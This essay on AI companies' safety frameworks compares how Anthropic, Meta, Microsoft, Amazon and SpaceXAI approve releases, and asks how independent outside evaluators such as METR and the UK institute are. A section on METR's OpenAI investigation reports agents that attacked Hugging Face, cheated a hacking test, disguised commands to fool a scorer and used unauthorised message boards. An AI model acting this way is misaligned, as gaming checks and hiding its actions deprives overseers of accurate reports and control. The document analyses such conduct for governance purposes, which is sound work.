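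Declaring that it had met the threshold placed little burden on Anthropic, because the policy did not require a pause. The policy did require an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. But Anthropic's declaration was about expected progress, and the company said that current models had not provided the evidence. On a strict reading, a report that covered only current models might include no highly capable model, so it would not yet need an outside review. The officer would have to settle that question. Since Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in August, the next is due by the end of February 2027. The Trust could avoid the ambiguity by requesting an outside review now.

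The declaration fits both accounts of the rewrite. Defenders can say that Anthropic was honest about an alarming development because honesty no longer carried a penalty under the policy, while critics can say that the company crossed its most important threshold and the policy did not make it stop. Both are right about what happened. Investors may have welcomed the news, since the S-1 describes AI that improves AI as the way to stay ahead.

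On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January, and Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

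Nothing in the policy appears to have required the delay. Neither of its commitments to delay because of competitors seems to have applied in November, when OpenAI and Google were close behind and OpenAI was still repairing its own controls. For other circumstances, Anthropic had said only that it would strongly consider pausing. Amodei and the officer had the authority to delay the run, and Amodei explained the decision publicly. The policy did not require them to ask the board or the Trust.

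The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of the rewrite. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic paused on its own, shortly before a planned stock market listing. It also went further than its S-1 had suggested. Mowshowitz had read the October version as ruling out slowing down alone. If the company's $450 billion in cloud agreements were spread evenly over the contract period, six weeks would cost between $5 billion and $7 billion. The real cost of the delay is lower because Anthropic can use much of that capacity to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait.

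The effect on safety may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can apply the results when the large run begins. The security improvements could still be worth much more than those few days if staff complete them before the new model exists.

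Amodei and the officer can start the run in January if they think those improvements are good enough. They don't have to publish the standard they use, and they need the Trust's approval only if they rely heavily on marginal risk in a Risk Report. If the work is unfinished by then, the trustees can ask for a briefing and urge their directors to intervene, but the run can begin before those discussions end.

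## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI also train frontier models. SpaceXAI was Elon Musk's start-up xAI until his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026. None of the four companies' safety frameworks describes anything like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Staff who think a model is too dangerous to release have to persuade executives or, failing that, board directors, whom the frameworks barely mention.

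### The versions in force

Meta (2025) published its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025 and replaced it with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) referred instead to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which could be version 2 under a new name or a successor to it. Meta does not seem to have published a text with that title, so version 2 is still the best guide to its rules.

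Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026 and replaced a version from a year earlier. It is Microsoft's main safety framework, and the company has also aligned it with the new laws in Europe, California and New York. OpenAI uses the same title for its compliance framework.

xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 and replaced it in December with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The current version, by xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and still uses the old company name. Amazon apparently still relies on the Frontier Model Safety Framework it published in February 2025, although it promised to revisit the document at least once a year.

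| | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | Version 2, April 2026 | February 2026 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
| Who approves a release | Chief AI officer, or possibly the director of alignment and risk | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | "Senior leadership" | Not stated |
| Who runs the framework | Director of alignment and risk, under the chief AI officer | Company-wide AI governance programme | Company-wide responsible AI programme; model team, security and legal staff receive alarms | Unnamed "risk owners", with legal and compliance reviews |
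| Board's role | Oversees compliance; no committee named | Oversees the framework; no committee named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What stops a release | Risk above "moderate" after safeguards | Risk above "medium" after safeguards | A critical capability without appropriate safeguards | Risk the company judges unacceptable |
| Outside review | Experts "where appropriate" | Third parties, to a degree that suits the model's risk | Specialist testers, but no review of decisions | None promised |

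### Approval at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft uses general benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering as leading indicators. A model that does very well on them gets a deeper assessment of five dangers: weapons, cyber attack, autonomy, loss of control and manipulation. Microsoft has defined four risk levels, from low to critical, for the first three and is still working on levels for the other two. If a model is rated high or critical, staff add safeguards and test it again until it is rated medium or low.

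Staff then write a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, in which they must argue that the safeguards are adequate, the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the model can be deployed securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision, and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model can do.

These officers' job is to govern AI, so they are probably further from the release schedule than the people who built the model. This is close to the separation that the EU Code suggests. But Microsoft does not name the officers or limit who may act as their delegate, and a delegate from the product team would undo most of the benefit of that separation.

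Microsoft's framework is also the only one of the four that expressly provides for independent internal audit, as Schuett recommended. Microsoft does not say how often the auditors look at frontier models or which directors see their findings. More broadly, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a central process checks before release that teams have dealt with the risks of their AI systems.

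At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in outsiders. Some outsiders run their own tests, while others review Microsoft's. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company has also worked on evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and has set up a testing alliance with 18 universities. None of these arrangements obliges Microsoft to let an outsider review a particular release decision.

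Microsoft's framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft sells access to many OpenAI models that fall well below that threshold. Its ordinary AI governance rules still apply to them, but for catastrophic risk its customers depend mainly on OpenAI's decisions.

At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any result above a critical threshold to three people: the senior vice-president whose staff developed the model, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. The last two work outside the development team, so the vice-president cannot easily hide an alarming result. But the rule covers only results above the threshold, so if testers thought a model was just below it and a colleague disagreed, the chief security officer might not hear about the disagreement.

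Amazon's senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes what the company calls a go/no-go decision. Amazon does not define senior leadership, which could include the vice-president whose model is awaiting release. Amazon has at least used the framework. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (July 2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues judged the model safe to release. Outsiders could criticise the published assessment, but Amazon was assessing its own model.

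### Ergo and the limits of a hosted-model policy

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* attributes the model to the company's Amazon Frontier Model Research unit. Ergo scored below the best closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, on Amazon's own software test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

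Amazon wrote its framework mainly for models that it hosts itself. The framework describes input and output filters as the first and last line of defence, but anyone who downloads Ergo can run it without them. Protecting the weights from theft also doesn't help once they are public. Amazon promises to train its models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but if that fails, it cannot recall the copies. The decision to release Ergo therefore depended very heavily on the judgement that the model was below the critical thresholds, and Amazon has not said who made that judgement.

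Amazon also measures those thresholds against a moving baseline, unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help to make and use a weapon reliably, and that help goes materially beyond other publicly available research or tools. Ergo is now publicly available, so on a literal reading a later Amazon model would have to offer materially more help than Ergo to cross the threshold.

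Meta's rules for open releases are more careful. If it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will first train the model on dangerous subjects to see how capable a determined user could make it.

### The head of the laboratory decides

Meta is more open than Microsoft or Amazon about who approves a model. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk jointly assign the model a risk level before staff add safeguards. One passage of the framework then lets either of them approve the release, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Under either passage, the chief AI officer can approve the release over the director's objection.

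Meta's chief AI officer is Alexandr Wang. Meta invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI, to hire him, and then put him in charge of a new effort to build advanced models (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). Wang is the person who most needs a successful release, yet he approves releases and supervises the director of alignment and risk, who is the person most likely to object.

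Meta describes a "Lines of Defense" system that resembles the three lines model. An internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. But Meta does not describe the governance function as internal audit or say that it reports to the board. Meta is also writing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework to the governance function, Wang and the director. It mentions no exception for complaints about Wang, whereas Anthropic has a separate rule for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

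Meta has adopted one useful form of independence at a lower level of the company. It withholds some safety tests from the teams that train the models, so that they cannot train a model to pass them. Meta has reason to be careful because, when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported benchmark results from specially tuned models that differed from the ones it gave the public. Williams reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later admitted that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

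### When each company would stop

Microsoft has the firmest rule. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment until its protections improve. It does not say who would order the pause. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model with such a risk, so its researchers could continue developing it.

Meta's rule used to be similar to Microsoft's. According to the change log for version 2, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. It also lowered the threshold for both levels, from models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to models that "substantially contribute" to one. More models will therefore be rated high or critical, and Meta may proceed with any of them once it has reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

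That could be a good exchange, since a ban that almost never applies offers little protection. But Meta's wording is weakest for the most dangerous models. At the high level, it will restrict access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering, while at the critical level it will do so only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company might reasonably admit that perfect security is impossible, but it is harder to see why commercial considerations should limit the protection of a critical model and not of a less dangerous one.

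Meta's numerical limits vary a good deal in strictness. In cyber security, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until Meta has run harder tests. This trigger is cautious, because a model that solved each challenge on only 13% of its attempts would reach it. The chance of such a model failing ten times in a row is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%.

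Its example for biology is much looser. Before releasing a model above the moderate level, Meta wants safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get around the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests. The tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and Meta says it may demand more from more capable models. Even so, 40% is a low minimum for a safeguard meant to make a dangerous model safe to release.

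### Muse Wonder arrives before its report

Meta applied the new rules when it released Muse Wonder in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse before it added safeguards. With the safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, which was enough for a release under version 2. The first version may also have allowed the release, because a model had to be more dangerous to count as high risk under that version.

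Meta kept its promise about disclosure less well. Version 2 commits it to publishing a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The report must cover the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for the decision and the internal process that led to it. When Meta opened Muse Wonder to developers, it had published a model card with its conclusions, but not the full report. Meta responded that a report with more safety evaluations would be available soon, and that Muse Wonder was its most aligned model to date.

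Meta had done something similar with its previous new model, Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026. The 158-page safety report followed the next week. A week's delay is minor, and developers who used Muse Wonder on the first day at least had a model card, unlike the first users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But "timely" sets no deadline, and if an outside biologist found a flaw in the safeguards by reading the full report, customers would already have the model.

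### SpaceXAI removes its numbers

In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two clear limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit was very generous, but an outsider who ran MASK could have shown if the company had broken it.

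SpaceXAI dropped both limits in June 2026. It now promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", with a margin for safety. As written, this covers more than Amazon's rule because it also applies to development. But SpaceXAI does not define the risk tiers it refers to or identify who decides what is acceptable. Its governance section is one paragraph about following the law and conducting legal and compliance reviews.

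The change is harder to defend because the company removed its published limits just as it was reporting a greater danger. In December it believed that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. By June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning operations and writing exploits. However, it also added manipulation as a risk area and described its assessment process in more detail, in language that closely follows the EU Code.

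The framework requires some evaluation before every public release, but a full risk assessment only once a year. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Grok 4.6 reached the European market on 12 August (SpaceXAI, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.7 on 21 September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The company could have released all three versions in 11 weeks with only one full assessment.

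Grok 4.5 was the first test of the June framework, then eight days old. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model came out without a model card. SpaceXAI has published one, which covers honesty and flattery, among other things. If Park is right about the launch, the company still did not break its framework, which requires staff to document their results but not to publish them. The launch would be a bigger problem under SB 53, which requires a published transparency report.

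In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, although it had signed the Seoul commitments on transparency. It did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a safety report existed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, moved xAI down from fourth to seventh place in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

In a more serious case, New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, SpaceX and the social network X, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX had warned investors in a filing about modes designed to produce "less reserved" output, including one for images, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy'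 mode as a risk*.

The framework would probably not have prevented these images, because its main risk areas are weapons, cyber attack, loss of control and manipulation. But the allegation about ignored warnings is relevant to all of these areas. SpaceXAI lists "employee escalation" as one way to discover an incident, but does not say who must respond when an employee reports one. If staff did warn the company about the images and nobody acted, there is little reason to expect the company to act on a warning about a pathogen.

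### A board that answers to one person

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, and Musk is the majority owner of SpaceX. If directors at either company tried to stop a release he wanted, he could replace them. No single shareholder has that power at Microsoft or Amazon. Their directors could dismiss a chief executive who ignored a serious warning, but only if they knew about the warning.

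A controlling owner can also protect a cautious decision. Zuckerberg could delay a model for six months without fearing that other investors would remove him, much as Anthropic's founders can. The record of Grok releases gives little sign that Musk has used his position this way, although he has called AI an existential threat for more than a decade. At both companies, safety depends on one person's judgement, and neither framework gives anyone a way to challenge it.

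SpaceX's listing in June 2026 added a different kind of check because investors, as at Anthropic, can sue over a misleading filing. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes the company's disclosures about Grok as one of the best available views of the legal issues facing a frontier AI business. But the filing deals with losses to SpaceX and its investors. The company also published a less specific safety framework in the same month that its shares began trading, removing the only numerical limits on the model.

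### How these arrangements compare with Google's

Microsoft and Amazon are most similar to Google. All three fit frontier safety into a large existing system of security, legal and compliance work, and none names the people who approve releases. Microsoft and Amazon also have other profitable businesses to support them if a release is delayed. Neither identifies a board committee that hears about its framework, whereas Alphabet has a Risk and Compliance Committee that probably oversees Google's.

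Microsoft differs from Google in two ways that could change an outcome. Google's Launch Review forum belongs to the division that builds the models, while Microsoft gives the decision to executives responsible for governing AI. Microsoft would also pause development over any risk it could not sufficiently reduce, whereas Google's framework requires it to stop training only if its security is inadequate. If a model was secure against theft but kept trying to evade oversight, Microsoft would have to pause its development, while Google could continue training it.

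Unlike Google, Meta identifies the officers who decide, which makes it easier to hold them responsible afterwards. They are clearly not independent, since the senior one runs the laboratory. SpaceXAI, like Google, is vague about who approves a model, and it has not published a report as detailed as Google's on Gemini 4 Argon. Microsoft's arrangement is the best of the four on paper, but there seems to be no public case in which its executive officers refused a recommendation or paused a model, so outsiders don't know how it works under pressure.

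## Whether outside evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess

Outsiders usually have only a developer's own account of how its safety process works under pressure. Outside evaluators could provide a second account, because they test models or check the developer's reasoning about risk without working for it. Some refuse payment from the developers they assess, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need access to unreleased models and internal records for their most useful work, and a developer can withdraw that access much as a client can stop paying an auditor.

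### Four kinds of evaluator

METR is funded by donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but they give it free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. METR valued the tokens it used in its August investigation of OpenAI at about $400,000, less than 1% of those commitments. It could manage without free tokens, but much of its work would end if the companies withdrew its access.

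METR's right to publish depends on what it can negotiate. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open-weight model gpt-oss, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR got better terms in a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. *Backlist's METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that METR knew of no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it had noted.

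Companies do not have to take any particular action when METR reports a bad result. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey of AI use was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withdraw the report or change its plans.

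The UK AI Security Institute is a government body funded by British taxpayers, so its staff do not need OpenAI's money. But ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain have some reason to stay on good terms with them. Developers give the institute access by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. It publishes its own results on named models, and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

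The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was previously called the US AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI promised the institute early access to its next model in 2024. CAISI could download the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without asking for access, and it published a critical evaluation of them in 2025. With closed American models, the public often has to rely on the developer to report the results of outside evaluations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

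CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is closer than the other evaluators to the power to make a company withdraw a model. In June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department did not need a bad test result to do this, and a government can use the same power for reasons that have little to do with safety.

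Commercial testers usually work for the developer and depend on repeat business. They do publish alarming results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one hacking test, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high score also makes the client's product look capable, so a finding that the client's safeguards had failed would be a better test of a tester's independence.

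| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | Commercial testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, with free tokens from developers | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | Usually the developer |
| Whom the evaluator answers to | Its own board | British ministers | US Commerce Department | Owners and clients |
| Who grants access to closed models | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
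| Who may publish | METR, on terms that vary by agreement | The institute | CAISI, though developers often report the results | Depends on the contract |
| What must follow from a bad result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing automatic, but the department can impose export controls | Nothing, unless the contract provides for it |

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most in-depth examination of a developer so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

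Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's own index of test scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's access to unreleased models affected its estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was also free to discount evidence it thought poor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.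 METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

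The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubled rate of progress, so readers needed to know how close the company was to 2 and how unsure it was of that figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outsider could have established this from the public version alone.

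The evidence for the acceleration is harder to check. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges in a translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

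Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. This is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a second evaluator or a government institute, which could check METR's interpretation without publishing the details. That interpretation needs checking because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

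METR published its report on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who credited the work to her colleagues, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It gave expected progress as the reason, and McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, so METR may not have changed the decision. But it would have been awkward for Anthropic to say nothing after METR's report.

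### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may stay private. It must also arrange one when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so management alone cannot block that finding. A future report with redactions like those in METR's assessment would very probably qualify.

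A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. There is a fair argument that the November announcement settled this for current models. Anthropic said it had met the threshold, which counts expected as well as observed progress, and the policy says the threshold is meant to match the definition of a highly capable model. Current models are also the ones now speeding up the research.

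The announcement may still not be enough, because it relied on future models and a strict reading would require a model that has already crossed the threshold. The policy also lists Risk Reports with outside review among the company's plans at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. If the officer takes the strict view, the February 2027 report may need a review only if the Trust asks for one. The model that begins pretraining in January is unlikely to be ready by then, so a review might not be automatically required until the following report, which could come as late as August.

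The rules for choosing a reviewer are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults the board about the choice and needs the Trust's approval. Management still proposes the names, but a trustee with no shares can therefore reject a reviewer whom management likes.

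The policy does not expressly forbid Anthropic from paying its reviewers. It only advises against choosing a team whose income and reputation depend "entirely" on continued work for Anthropic and its peers. A firm that earned 70% of its income from AI developers could argue that it met this standard.

Reviewers see nearly everything in the report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

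Outside reviewers' comments are likely to arrive after Anthropic's executives have approved the report. Reviewers get the report within a week of the directors and trustees receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. METR took longer with the August report, publishing its reviews of the misalignment section on 20 October and the automated research section on 5 November. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. Even then, the policy would not oblige anyone to follow the reviewers' advice.

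### Six days at OpenAI

METR had far less time at OpenAI. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they attacked Hugging Face in July. They had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR again accepted no payment.

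OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' private reasoning. To read them all in the six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day, and a single transcript can be very long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. METR warned that the reading agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One described malicious and deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was either.

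The investigation still produced findings that both OpenAI's critics and its staff could use. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on their hacking test within about four hours of opening a shared message board. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately disguised one command as another. They mostly seemed to be trying to fool an automatic scorer, and only rarely people.

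The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way under different conditions.

The agreed scope excluded many of the questions that matter most for governance. METR focused almost entirely on events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not whether a warning in May had reached anyone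 with the authority to stop the tests.

Redactions were a much smaller problem at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In the opening of its report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the report notes. Anthropic let METR investigate a broad question in depth but then redacted much of the evidence, while OpenAI set a narrow question and let METR publish most of the answer. An evaluator with excellent publication rights can therefore still miss the main problem if the company decides what the evaluator may investigate.

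### The British tests of Astra

The UK institute tested what a model could do, which is easier to assess from outside than a company's decisions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and had not planted a way in. Both Astra models did original security research to find one, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

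The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. A real attacker would have to get past OpenAI's filters first and might then face a security team. The institute disclosed the mistake itself, which makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

Earlier tests show how quickly these results go out of date. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a smaller and weakly defended network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Eight months later, the institute's hardest network was no longer hard enough to separate the best models.

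The British institute's results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber attack. This confirmation is useful, but OpenAI had announced Astra's rating three months earlier, so the institute was agreeing with a company that had already reported bad news about its own model. It would be a harder test of independence if the company rated a model below Critical and the institute disagreed. The institute could publish its results, but the company could still release the model and be slower to share the next one.

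The tests also did not settle whether OpenAI should have released Astra, because that depended on how well the safeguards worked, and the institute had switched them off to measure the model's full ability. The choice of test also affects how dangerous a model appears, and a developer that can choose its testers can in effect choose the tests. Irregular found that Astra solved none of the challenges in its highest category, "Elite", which sounds more reassuring than a network breached in every completed run.

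### Auditors who did not need to please the client

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years.

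For those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had recorded a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

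Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest reduction compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator, which could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, concentrated its penalties on extreme offenders.

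Like the Gujarati plants, AI developers choose their evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. An evaluator that wants to see next year's model has a reason to judge this year's leniently, even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR's refusal of fees therefore solves only part of the problem. The closest equivalent to a central pool would be a body that controlled access to models, so that a developer could not choose its evaluator or end an assessment because it disliked the findings.

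A factory's emissions have a true value that a second engineer can measure. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. If the UK institute reports that a model can breach a network, another team can run the same test. It is harder to check a judgement that the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Two honest evaluators might disagree about that for months, and repeating their work would not show which of them was right.

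Repeat checks could still work well for the measurable part. Suppose an evaluator ran 50 tests on a model and softened five of the results to please the developer. A second team that repeated ten tests chosen at random would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. An evaluator that cared about its reputation would probably not take that risk, even with the other 40 tests unchecked.

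Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. With three qualified evaluators and seven developers, a lottery would stop a company from picking the most lenient evaluator, but the same few people would keep dealing with each other. It would also expose developers' secrets to more evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes no sensitive information was exposed, but a developer could reasonably ask about such incidents before giving an unfamiliar evaluator access.

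The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and supervised all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It also took place under a regulator with the power to punish. Without that power, accurate reports about AI would still be worth having because they would inform the public, but there is much less reason to expect developers to respond as the factories did.

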